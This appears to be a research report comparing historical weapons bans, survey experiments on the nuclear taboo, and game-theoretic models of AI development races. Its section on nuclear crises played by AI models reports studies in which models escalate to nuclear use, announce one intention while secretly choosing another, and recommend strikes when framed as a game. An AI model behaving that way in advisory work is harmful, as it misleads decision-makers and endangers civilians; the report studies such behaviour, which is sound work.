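Campaigners for AI restraint could copy the Ottawa process by gathering those willing to sign an agreement, setting a date and going ahead without those who would block it. They would find it harder to shift the burden of proof to their opponents, because AI companies can point to customers and revenue, whereas generals struggled to show that mines were worth keeping.

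The withdrawals are a more troubling precedent. Only some members of the landmine treaty had a hostile neighbor outside it, but every frontier developer has close rivals, any of which might refuse to join an agreement. A rule against leaving once a race became intense may not solve this problem, because developers that expected such a race would have reason to leave early, as Russia's neighbors did.

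## Comparing the bans that held with those that failed

The norms against poison gas, nuclear weapons and landmines have all held at least in part. Those three cases alone cannot show why, because norms that failed may have had the same advantages. Two norms that failed in the Second World War are useful comparisons, the rules on submarine attacks against merchant ships and the promises not to bomb cities. Britain and Germany broke both after accepting them, but never used gas against each other in that war.

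### Submarines and merchant ships

Under the traditional law of naval war, a warship could sink an enemy warship without warning, but it had to stop and search a merchant ship and get the crew to safety before sinking it. Submarines could hardly do this because they survive by hiding, are easy to ram or shell once they surface, and have no room for another ship's crew.

German submarines mostly followed the rules at the start of the First World War, as Scharre and Lamberth (2022) recount in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*. But Britain had been arming its merchant ships since 1913. It told the United States that these ships would never fire first, while telling their captains to fire on any submarine clearly chasing them. In February 1915, after Britain had closed off the North Sea, Germany announced that it would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. American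 protests brought periods of restraint, but in January 1917 Germany abandoned restraint entirely, hoping to break the stalemate.

After the war Britain proposed abolishing submarines. France and others refused, so a 1930 treaty and a 1936 protocol repeated the old rules. On September 3, 1939, Hitler ordered German submarines to obey them. Britain armed its merchant ships again, and even unarmed ships could now radio a submarine's position to the navy. Within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on several kinds of merchant ship. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

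### Bombing cities

In 1899 governments banned dropping explosives from balloons, and in 1907 they banned bombarding undefended towns. Neither rule prevented First World War air raids, which killed about 1,400 people in Britain. In 1923 negotiators drafted rules that allowed bombing military targets near civilians only in some circumstances, but governments never adopted them. When war broke out in September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the governments involved not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed.

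Germany then bombed Warsaw, arguing that the 1907 rule did not cover the city because it had defenses. Poland could do almost nothing in return. Hitler was more careful with Britain, which could retaliate, and kept the decision to order "terror attacks" for himself.

Britain and Germany abandoned restraint in steps. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,000 civilians in Rotterdam, but Allied newspapers reported 30,000 dead. Britain began bombing industrial targets in German cities, with aircraft too inaccurate to hit only those targets. On August 24 several German crews lost their way at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler promised to "eradicate" British cities, and soon both sides were bombing civilians on purpose.

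Scharre and Lamberth use economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a "focal point" to explain the difference between gas and bombing. Enemies who can barely communicate need a limit so simple that each expects the other to recognize it. "No gas" is such a limit, while "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom. The rules on bombing raised similar questions, so each government could believe it was only responding to the other's attacks. Leaders could also keep gas in depots, but they could not stop bomber crews from getting lost.

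### Legro's test

Legro (1997), in *Which norms matter?*, compared these two norms with the one against gas to see whether a norm's strength before the war predicted what states did during it. Legro measured strength by three features, none of which depends on how the war turned out:

- *Specificity* is how clearly the rules define what they forbid, and how well people understand them.
- *Durability* is how long the rules have been in force and how well they have survived violations.
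- *Concordance* is how widely governments accept the rules in treaties and diplomacy.

On these measures the submarine rules were the strongest of the three, because they were detailed, rested on old naval law and had wide formal support. The norm against bombing cities was the weakest, because governments had never agreed on a text. The norm against gas came in between, since Italy had recently violated the Geneva Protocol in Ethiopia, and the United States and Japan had not ratified it. Strength did not determine how long each norm lasted. The submarine rules collapsed first, the promises about bombing lasted a few months longer, and the norm against gas survived the war in Europe.

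Legro found that the organizational culture of each armed service, meaning its settled beliefs about how to fight, better predicted whether restraint would hold. The German navy's submarine officers saw their boats as weapons against trade and prepared to use them that way. The Royal Navy was built around the battleship and gave submarines a minor role, and Britain followed the submarine rules for longer. The Royal Air Force had justified its existence as a separate service by long-range bombing, while the German air force mainly expected to support armies. Neither country's army placed much value on gas. Culture affected which weapons were ready, which plans officers offered and how they interpreted the enemy's behavior, so political leaders chose from options their services had already prepared.

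This account fits the timing of the bombing war better than the theory that it escalated by accident. Britain was attacking German industrial cities three months before off-course German crews bombed London.

But it rests on only three norms and a handful of countries, and culture is harder to measure than a treaty. A researcher who already knows how a military service behaved may interpret its culture to match. Norms may also shape culture, as Price and Tannenwald argued about the armies' lack of preparation for gas warfare. In that case a norm has most of its effect years before a crisis, by influencing what an organization trains for.

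Another, simpler explanation for the submarine result is that although the rules were specific, a captain who obeyed them risked losing the boat. Scharre and Lamberth treat the ability to comply as a separate condition, which Legro's three measures don't capture.

### Which weapons tolerate a ban

Lawyers have compared a wider range of weapons. Watts's *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015) lists six qualities that affect whether states will accept limits on a weapon: its effectiveness, its novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether military medicine can treat the wounds it causes, whether it disrupts the existing order, and its notoriety. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has a similar list of eight factors, adding how narrow and clear the ban is and which states join it. Both regard effectiveness as probably the most important factor,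 and states seldom give up a weapon that does something no other weapon can.

Two weapons covered by the same UN convention illustrate this. Burns from incendiary weapons are very painful and can kill long after the attack, but flamethrowers reach into bunkers and caves where few other weapons can. In 1980 states only restricted the use of incendiaries near civilians. Blinding lasers offered little that a rifle did not, and doctors could not repair the damage to the eyes. States rejected a Swedish proposal to ban them in the original negotiations but agreed to a ban in 1995, before any army had deployed such a weapon. By then, negotiators had found wording that left armies free to use lasers for range-finding and targeting.

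A weapon's usefulness only partly explains whether a ban on it holds. Armies have mostly kept to an 1899 ban on bullets that expand in the body, although police forces and hunters prefer these bullets because they stop a target more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander.

Scharre and Lamberth combine these factors into two questions, whether states want a limit and whether they could make one work. They rate 44 attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. By their ratings, 29 had at least some success, six failed outright, three were short-lived, three collapsed after the Cold War, and the results of three are unknown. Complete bans did better than rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances. For example, a 1980 protocol on how armies could use landmines failed, while the 1997 ban largely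 worked until the recent withdrawals. But the 1997 ban also had a large public campaign behind it.

Legal force seems to have made little difference. All six arrangements without a binding treaty had some success, including unspoken American and Soviet restraint on anti-satellite weapons. But researchers cannot count unspoken agreements that never took hold, so these successes may be less encouraging for voluntary commitments on AI than they appear.

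Two old limits on guns show how much foreign rivalry affects whether a ban holds. Japan's rulers took control of gunmaking in 1607 and let it dwindle for about 250 years, during which the country had no serious foreign enemy. That period ended after American warships arrived in 1853. In England, Henry VIII restricted guns to the rich in 1523 and reversed the policy twenty years later, when the country went to war with France.

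For decades, nuclear arms control required agreement between only two countries, an advantage Henry VIII lacked. It weakened as other countries became important. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defenses because of North Korea and Iran, and Russia complained that the ban on intermediate-range missiles did not bind China. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted better. Many people once expected 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within a few decades, but there are only nine, partly because the weapons are hard to build. Scientists and strategists had worked out the case for arms control before governments took it up. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls on AI researchers to take a similar leading role.

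### Six conditions, six weapons

These comparisons point to six conditions that might help a restraint norm survive. The scores below are judgments based on what leaders believed at the time. For instance, many leaders thought bombing cities could win a war, although it did not break civilian morale.

| Norm | Clear line | Low or replaceable usefulness | Visible violations | Few possessors | Critical actors took part | Reciprocity | Result |
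|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gas in battle, 1939–45 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes | Mostly held |
| No nuclear use since 1945 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | In practice, without a treaty | Partly | Held |
| No antipersonnel mines since 1997 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Held widely, now weaker |
| No blinding lasers since 1995 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Held |
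| No surprise attacks on merchant ships, 1939–45 | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Weak | Failed |
| No bombing of cities, 1939–45 | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Failed |

A clear line is the only factor that separates the two failed bans from the other four. The submarine rules get a "No" for this factor, despite Legro's high score for specificity, because a captain could not tell whether an armed ship with a radio still counted as a merchant ship. Low usefulness nearly separates the two groups, but nuclear weapons are an exception. The main powers had formally accepted both failed norms, so the participation of critical actors was not enough to save them. Reciprocity worked in both directions, since fear of retaliation delayed the bombing of cities and actual retaliation then made it worse.

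### Why six cases prove little

With so few cases, a pattern like this can easily arise by chance. If coin tosses decided each yes or no in the six columns, at least one column would match the results perfectly about 9 percent of the time. The true risk is higher, because whoever fills in the table already knows which norms failed. Schelling used gas to illustrate focal points, so the gas case is poor evidence that the idea applies more widely.

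Clear bans also tend to cover weapons that states do not much want, because states find it easier to draw a clear line around them, as they did with blinding lasers. To separate the effects of clarity and low demand, a researcher would need examples of clear bans on very useful weapons, which are rare, and of vague rules about useless ones, which people seldom record.

The choice of cases is another problem. Historians write about famous successes and spectacular failures, and even Scharre and Lamberth's list of 44 attempts leaves out every weapon that nobody tried to restrain. They acknowledge that arms control is the exception. Several of the successes on their list, such as the bans on weapons on the moon and the seabed, prohibited things that states had little reason to do. Ratings also go out of date. In 2022 they counted the limits on American and Russian nuclear arsenals as a success,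 but the last treaty setting those limits has since expired.

Survivorship bias, the error of judging a risk only from the cases that came through it, also affects the evidence on nuclear weapons. If ten separate crises each carried a 10 percent chance of nuclear use, all ten would still end safely about 35 percent of the time, and the record would then look like proof of a strong taboo. If one of them had led to all-out nuclear war, there might be no historians left to record it. The bias is weaker for limited use, because many people would have survived to write about it. The absence of a nuclear strike in Vietnam is therefore better evidence of restraint than the absence of all-out nuclear war.

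### Scoring a limit on self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. A norm limiting it would bind frontier developers more than armies, so weapons bans are only a loose comparison. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, notes that some find nuclear analogies helpful for AI while others think they distract from what is new about AI.

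| Condition | Score | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Clear line | No | Somebody may yet find a simple limit |
| Low or replaceable usefulness | No | Nobody knows how large the gains will be |
| Visible violations | No | Monitoring of chips might reveal some |
| Few possessors | Yes | Cheaper training could add more |
| Critical actors take part | Not yet | One refusal could be enough to defeat the norm |
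| Reciprocity | Partly | Depends on how quickly a lead grows |

The most serious weakness of a ban on AI self-improvement is the lack of a clear line. Scharre and Lamberth, writing about military AI, compare a promise of "no AI" to a nineteenth-century promise of "no industrialization," and expect states to do better with limits on particular uses. Self-improvement is a particular use, but it comes in degrees. A model may fix a bug, suggest an experiment, run a hundred experiments or design its own successor. "No AI in AI research" would be as simple as "no gas," but it would forbid things developers do every day. Any rule that allowed some of these uses and banned others would invite the same arguments that undid the limits on bombing.

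Restraint is probably harder when states or developers don't know how useful a technology will be. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) judged a specific treaty on those weapons unlikely in the near future, largely because states did not yet know how effective the weapons would be. There was similar uncertainty about gas in 1915. Germany feared that France would use it first, and false newspaper reports of a French gas shell may have sped up the German program. A developer that suspects a rival of secret progress has the same reason to hurry.

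AI development could become easier to monitor. Inspectors could examine a developer's software, but the developer could change it as soon as they left. Chips are easier to track, and large data centers are hard to hide. Monitoring both would show how much computing a developer was doing but not whether an AI system was directing the research.

Reciprocity is the hardest condition to score. In 1940 either side could have answered a gas attack with gas within days. A developer that discovers a violation after six months can respond by dropping its own restraint. But if AI self-improvement is fast, the violator may already be too far ahead for that response to make a difference. If it is slow, the threat to respond in kind could deter violations well. Researchers disagree about which is more likely.

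The proposed norm has only one clear "Yes" out of six, so it looks more like the rules on bombing than the ban on gas. Nuclear restraint is a reason not to treat this as a forecast, since it has lasted without a general treaty and despite the weapon's enormous value. But AI self-improvement is so far harder to identify than the use of a nuclear weapon, which is unmistakable.

If Legro was right, these conditions matter less than what the developers' own staff prepare to do. A company that hands most of its research to AI systems will eventually have few people who can do that research without them. Keeping a promise to limit self-improvement would then mean stopping most of its research.

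## Survey experiments and simulated crises

Historical comparisons of weapons bans rest on few cases, and nobody can rerun a war with one thing changed. Survey experiments can do something close to that with an invented crisis. Researchers change one detail of the story and randomly assign respondents to read different versions. With enough respondents, the groups are alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so if one group approves of a nuclear strike clearly more often than another, the changed detail is almost certainly the reason. But these experiments measure opinions about imaginary events, and most respondents will never have a say in using a nuclear weapon.

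### Approval rises with military advantage

Early research on the nuclear taboo dealt mostly with leaders and archives. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested ordinary Americans instead. Daryl Press told a reporter that the team had expected a strong aversion to nuclear weapons and wanted to know how large an incentive people would need before they reluctantly agreed to use them (Pacific Standard, *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms*). The aversion was weak, and willingness to use nuclear weapons rose dramatically when they were better than conventional weapons at destroying an important target. If people held a strict taboo, the size of the advantage would hardly matter to them.

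In 2017 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested how Americans would react to a much higher death toll. According to War on the Rocks, their respondents read that Iran had started a war that had already killed more than 10,000 American service members. The president could invade, which would probably kill another 20,000 American troops, or attack a major Iranian city from the air. Depending on the version, the air attack was a conventional or nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, or a nuclear strike that would kill two million. About 60 percent approved of the nuclear strike that would kill 100,000. Almost 60 percent approved of the one that would kill two million, and Sagan said the difference was not statistically significant, according to The Harvard Crimson (2017).

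Sagan and Valentino later worked with Janina Dill on a study that added France, Israel and the United Kingdom. According to Schwartz (2024), in *When Foreign Countries Push the Button*, people in those countries largely responded as Americans had. Support was lowest in the United Kingdom.

Schwartz's own experiments, three in the United States and one in India, varied which country launched the strike. People approved of a nuclear attack by an ally about as much as one by their own government. They approved less when the attacker was not an ally, but this was also true of conventional attacks, so the difference is little evidence about attitudes to nuclear weapons in particular. A norm depends on onlookers who will punish violators, but Schwartz's results suggest that the public in allied countries might not demand any punishment.

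People answer questions about rules very differently from questions about crises. In a survey by UMass Amherst, 83 percent of Americans said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on an area where civilians live. Many people evidently support the rule but would approve of breaking it in a crisis. The crisis question is the better test of a restraint norm, because the norm has to hold even when breaking it would bring a benefit. But it probably overstates support for nuclear use, because the scenario presents that benefit as certain. Respondents in the Iran study were told how many American soldiers the bomb would save, which no president would know.

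### Precedent and morality

Americans who opposed nuclear use in the 2013 study seemed to do so mainly because they feared setting a precedent that might lead other countries to use nuclear weapons against Americans or their allies.

In a 2025 study described in CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, Sagan and Valentino compared the warning about precedent with other arguments. Most earlier experiments had shown people one argument at a time, but this one paired arguments for nuclear use with arguments against it, as in a real debate. Most messages had little effect once people had read a counterargument. The warning about precedent still lowered support for nuclear use, and it moved opinion much more than legal and moral arguments did.

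These results favor the view that non-use is a prudent tradition rather than a taboo, at least among the American public. Sagan helped develop the idea of a tradition, but other researchers have found moral influences too. Schwartz cites experiments in which support for nuclear use fell after people read about ethical norms or a vivid account of what a nuclear attack does to civilians. Those effects might not last once people hear a counterargument, and none of the experiments found anything close to an absolute prohibition.

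### Which weapons people reject

*Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin 2026) compared six kinds of weapon in a single experiment. In January 2023, 1,046 American adults read about a conflict in which Japan faced both China and Russia. Each respondent saw ten pairs of possible American strikes on a munitions factory and picked one from each pair. The strikes varied randomly in weapon, target country, chance of success (65 or 95 percent) and number of deaths ("some," "many" or "a massive amount").

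The number of deaths influenced people most. This seems to contradict the Iran study, in which twenty times as many deaths made almost no difference. The wording may explain the discrepancy. Allison and colleagues avoided exact figures partly because large numbers can numb people, and people may respond to "a massive amount" but not to "two million". Their respondents also compared strikes side by side, which makes a difference in deaths hard to overlook.

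The type of weapon affected people's choices even when deaths and the chance of success were equal. People preferred cyberattacks, followed by conventional weapons, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and finally nuclear weapons. They chose nuclear strikes 32.7 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if they had been indifferent to the type of weapon. When a nuclear strike was likely to succeed and the non-nuclear alternative had only moderate odds, 76 percent chose the alternative.

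That is much more reluctance than Press and colleagues found in 2013. Allison and colleagues point out that their respondents had a wider choice of weapons. Another difference is that China and Russia could retaliate with nuclear weapons, while the adversary in the 2013 study had none. The aversion Allison and colleagues found may therefore be partly fear of retaliation.

An earlier experiment removed that fear and produced a different ranking. In it, 2,350 Americans and Britons read a story about a war with North Korea in which air strikes had already disabled the country's nuclear and chemical weapons. An American and British force was advancing slowly and losing many soldiers, so its commanders proposed a bombing campaign, which was conventional, nuclear or chemical depending on the version. Respondents correctly judged nuclear weapons to be more destructive and less discriminating than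 chemical ones but objected more to the chemical strikes.

A follow-up survey suggested why. People associated chemical weapons with terrorists and "rogue states," and nuclear weapons with modern, powerful countries, though they did not generally consider chemical weapons less moral or less legal than nuclear ones. Price found much the same in the history of gas, where restraint had become a mark of a "civilized" nation. The stigma on a weapon may therefore depend more on who is known for using it than on what it does.

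The two studies reached different results on whether people consider gas or nuclear weapons worse. Allison and colleagues found only a small gap between the two weapons, so naming a different enemy or reminding respondents about Syria might reverse it. Both studies found that people have moral views about categories of weapons, which a simple count of deaths and benefits would not predict.

### Do these answers say anything about leaders?

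Nuclear taboo theory is mainly about presidents and their advisers, and members of the public do not order nuclear strikes. Gelpi and Assaf (2020), in *The Trump Taboo Test*, add that the experiments use fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. Other studies have found large gaps between officials' and the public's views, and experienced players in wargames have often been very reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

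One reply is that leaders pay attention to public opinion even if they do not share it. Researchers tested this between October 2024 and January 2025 on 103 members of the British parliament and more than 800 American and British government employees in policy jobs. Participants imagined being national security advisers. In one scenario, Iran ignored a public warning of nuclear retaliation and attacked military bases with nerve agents, killing about 4,700 of the adviser's country's troops and 6,100 civilians. Some participants then read that 81 percent of the public supported a nuclear response, and others that 81 percent opposed it.

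| Participants | Likely to advise a nuclear strike, public opposed | Likely to advise a nuclear strike, public in favor |
|---|---|---|
| US government employees | 34% | 57% |
| UK government employees | 26% | 42% |
| UK members of parliament | 19% | 35% |

The result for members of parliament narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, probably because so few of them took part. Public opinion had less influence in a second scenario, in which North Korea had already used nuclear weapons, and its effect was significant only among British government employees.

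This is good evidence that opinion polls could push nuclear advice in either direction. In the first column, a third of the American officials would probably have advised a nuclear strike against the wishes of most of the public, although they had a conventional option. In 1990, by contrast, General Powell dismissed the idea of using nuclear weapons against Iraq. But the surveyed officials were government employees recruited through an online platform, and few of them are likely ever to advise a president about nuclear weapons.

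The surveys may also miss how public opinion restrained leaders in the past. Nixon canceled Operation Duck Hook after large protests. Surveys count every respondent equally, but a norm depends on the people who care enough to march, resign or complain to an ally. A minority that would protest in large numbers against a nuclear strike might have more influence than a majority that would mildly approve of it.

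Nearly all of the best-known experiments also predate Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine. *Investigating the strength of the "nuclear taboo" after Russia's invasion of Ukraine* (2026), a conference paper presented in June, repeats some of them with 13,200 respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and India. Comparing answers to the same questions from before and after the invasion is the right way to find out whether the threats weakened the norm, but the conference abstract does not include the result of that comparison.

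### Nuclear crises played by AI models

Armed forces and foreign ministries have begun to use AI models for analysis. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a model could still influence which options those humans see. Legro found that political leaders in the Second World War chose from options their armed services had prepared. If AI models help prepare the options, it matters whether the models treat nuclear weapons as different from other weapons.

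In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 12 games, the players knew there was a deadline.

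In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic attack, a large nuclear strike on the enemy's homeland. The next table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signaling | Tactical use | Strategic threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
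| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline, but in every game with one.

The last column needs a correction because the game sometimes replaced a player's move with a more extreme one, to imitate the confusion of war. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, and only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. Payne explains this, but *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the totals still count the accidents as the models' own actions. At least one accident happened in 86 percent of the games, so some of the other figures may also be a little too high.

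Tannenwald tested for a taboo by looking at whether officials talked in private about a prohibition or only about targets and escalation. Claude and Gemini mostly failed this test because they usually discussed nuclear use as a practical tool. GPT-5.2 never expressed horror either, but it tried to limit its strikes to military targets and avoid cities. It seems to have learned the duty to spare civilians better than the taboo on nuclear weapons themselves. All three models treated total war as the outcome to avoid, while the human taboo forbids the first use of any nuclear weapon.

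### Why other tests give different answers

A larger study found much more restraint. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models multiple-choice questions about 151 situations involving nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. In the questions about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. The models chose nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model.

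Part of the gap between 2 percent and 95 percent comes from what each study counts. One of Payne's games contained about 31 decisions, and a game counted toward the 95 percent if it included even one nuclear strike. If every decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the setting. Jensen and colleagues asked for one decision at a time, whereas Payne's players faced an opponent who also escalated, and some were told that their opportunity might not come again or that defeat at the deadline would be final.

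The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 percent of cases. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, but in about 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect what the models have learned about each country's real policies, but a taboo in the strict sense should not depend so much on which country is being advised.

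*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) removed deterrence by having nine models advise a country that could destroy its opponent with nuclear weapons and face no retaliation. The instructions presented the decision as a move in an academic game, stated that the country's leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or morality. Five of the models recommended a launch in most cases whatever the circumstances, even when their side was already certain to win.

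The other models launched less often, and for some of them the rate depended on the language. When victory was already certain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a further test, Touchent kept the question in English and told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93 percent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, the model often mentioned the moral consequences and the millions of lives at stake, which the instructions had left out.

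Touchent suggests that Japanese texts preserve more of the memory of the atomic bombings. This is plausible but unproven, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 also stopped launching in French when victory was certain, and each condition had only 30 runs. The experiment does show that a model can have the capacity for moral restraint but exercise it only when something in the request elicits it.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games between models provide evidence about models but very little about how human leaders would behave. They also find the models' escalation unsurprising. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private, so models cannot learn from them.

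If Panda and Reddie are right, the models have learned only the public part of nuclear strategy, while much of Tannenwald's evidence for the taboo came from the private part. The human norm therefore seems to carry over only partly to AI advisers. Most models rarely recommend a nuclear strike when asked a single neutral question, but a deadline or an instruction to win can change that. None of these studies tested human experts on the same questions, so they cannot show whether an official under the same pressure would do better.

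### Would people support AI restraint if rivals did not?

Surveys about AI are so far less precise than the nuclear experiments. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, who judged six military uses of AI that differed in lethality and in how much control humans kept. Respondents did not reject military AI as a category, and those who saw AI as beneficial supported it more. To the researchers' surprise, people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive. They may think that because the technology is dangerous, their own country needs to have it, although the survey does not establish their reasons. If so, warnings about the dangers of AI could increase support for racing as well as for restraint.

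The most important unknown about restraint among AI developers is whether people would support it if rivals carried on. Nobody seems to have tested this well yet, either among the public or among the staff of AI companies. The statement that some staff signed in July 2026 is no substitute for a test, because people who sign a statement already agree with it. An experiment could easily test the question by telling all participants that their country's leading AI company had stopped training more powerful models, then telling half that its foreign rivals had stopped too and half that they had not.

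The nuclear experiments give some reason to expect support to fall in the second group. The most effective argument against nuclear use was that other countries might follow a bad American example. This argument appeals to self-interest, and it works because the other countries are still holding back. Once a rival has gone ahead, supporters of a pause would have to rely on the moral and legal arguments that moved people least.

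## Mathematical models and laboratory experiments on racing and tipping points

Whether one developer slows down may depend on how many others already have. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a simple mathematical model of this kind of dependence. In his threshold model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join a collective act, such as a riot or a strike, before that person joins too.

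In a simple threshold model, each of five AI developers slows down once a set number of others have. If their thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first slows down whatever the others do, which is enough for the second to follow. Those two are enough for the third, and so on until all five have slowed. If the second developer's threshold is 2 instead of 1, only the first slows down, because each of the other four needs at least two others to slow first.

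The average threshold has risen only from 2 to 2.2. An outsider comparing the two industries would probably conclude, wrongly, that their developers had very different values. The four holdouts are also closer to restraint than they look, because if any one of them slowed for an unrelated reason, such as a new law in its home country, the other three would follow.

The same arithmetic describes a collapse. If all five developers in the original group have slowed and the first one speeds up again, the developer with a threshold of 4 sees only three others holding back, so it speeds up too. That leaves too few for the developer with a threshold of 3, and the process continues until nobody is holding back.

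Some developers have said publicly roughly what their thresholds are. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at Davos in January 2026, when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement." If every developer waits for all the others to pause, none of them will, even though they would all like a joint pause. A promise that takes effect only once everyone has signed would solve that problem, but each signer would still have to trust the others to keep it.

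Granovetter's model weights every participant equally, but a frontier developer probably cares much more about whether the leader has slowed than about whether a company two years behind has.

### A committed minority in the laboratory

In 2018 Damon Centola and colleagues tested a related idea in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They set up ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. In each round, two members saw the same photograph of a face and each suggested a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one. Confederates who made up less than about a quarter of the group failed to change its choice. At about a quarter or more, they won over most or all of the others, and in one trial a single person made the difference between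 failure and success.

This experiment is clearer evidence of a tipping point than the histories of women's suffrage and landmines, because the researchers chose the size of the minority. But the participants had no reason to prefer one name to another, and they gained by switching to the new name once most of their partners used it. Developers often face the opposite incentive when deciding whether to show restraint, since a developer may gain more from racing when its rivals hold back.

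The experiment may be a better guide to practices where developers want to match one another, such as a common format for reporting safety tests. It also implies that a committed minority that rejects restraint might overturn an established norm just as quickly.

### A race between careful and careless developers

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modeled AI development as a game in which players can follow safety precautions or skip them. In the simplest version, two developers compete over many rounds. In each round they divide a market worth *b* in proportion to their speed. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and pays a cost *c* for its precautions, while an unsafe one moves at a higher speed *s* and pays nothing. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5, a developer earns the following in each round:

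| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Developer is unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

For example, an unsafe developer facing a safe one gets 1.5/2.5 of a market worth 4, or 2.4. The safe one gets the remaining 1.6, minus 1 for its precautions, which leaves 0.6.

Without a final prize and a risk of disaster, a developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. Two unsafe developers also earn twice as much as two safe ones, so precautions only lower earnings. The game becomes a dilemma only when the prize and the risk are added.

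In the main examples, the prize is 10,000 and goes to whoever first completes 100 steps of development, with ties sharing it. Spread over the length of the race, this adds 50 per round for each of two safe developers. It adds 150 for an unsafe developer with a safe rival, which wins alone in two-thirds of the time, and 75 for each of two unsafe ones. The market in each round hardly matters by comparison. But an unsafe developer may also suffer a disaster that costs it everything. If the chance of that is 60 percent, its average payoff is only 40 percent of what it would otherwise be:

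| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer is unsafe | 61 | 31 |

Both would now do better if both took precautions (51 each) than if neither did (31 each). But each still gains by skipping them, whatever the other does.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 such players who tend to copy whoever is doing better. When *s* = 1.5, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster:

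- Below 33 percent, players skip precautions, and they earn more on average than if all had been safe.
- Between 33 and 78 percent, they skip precautions although all would earn more by being safe.
- Above 78 percent, they take precautions without any outside pressure.

With more than two competitors, the middle range grows and the safe range disappears, because it becomes more likely that at least one player is unsafe and wins.

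Reciprocity helps little when the prize is close. A player that starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move does well in many repeated games, but in a short race the rival has already gained a lead by the time the player responds. Safe and reciprocating players win when the prize is so distant that earnings along the way matter more than the prize. Many in the industry expect AI research to speed up soon, so the short race is probably the better comparison.

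Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the average earnings of the players, who are all developers, so a disaster that harmed mainly the public would count for little. This is a reason for caution about their conclusion that skipping precautions is best when risk is low.

### Pledges backed by penalties

In Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, safe players can punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, but doing so also slows the punishers. Real developers might do this by reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. Severe punishment makes safety prevail throughout the middle range of risk, but it also suppresses fast development at low risk, where all players would have preferred it. Rewarding safe behavior avoids that problem in several of the cases examined.

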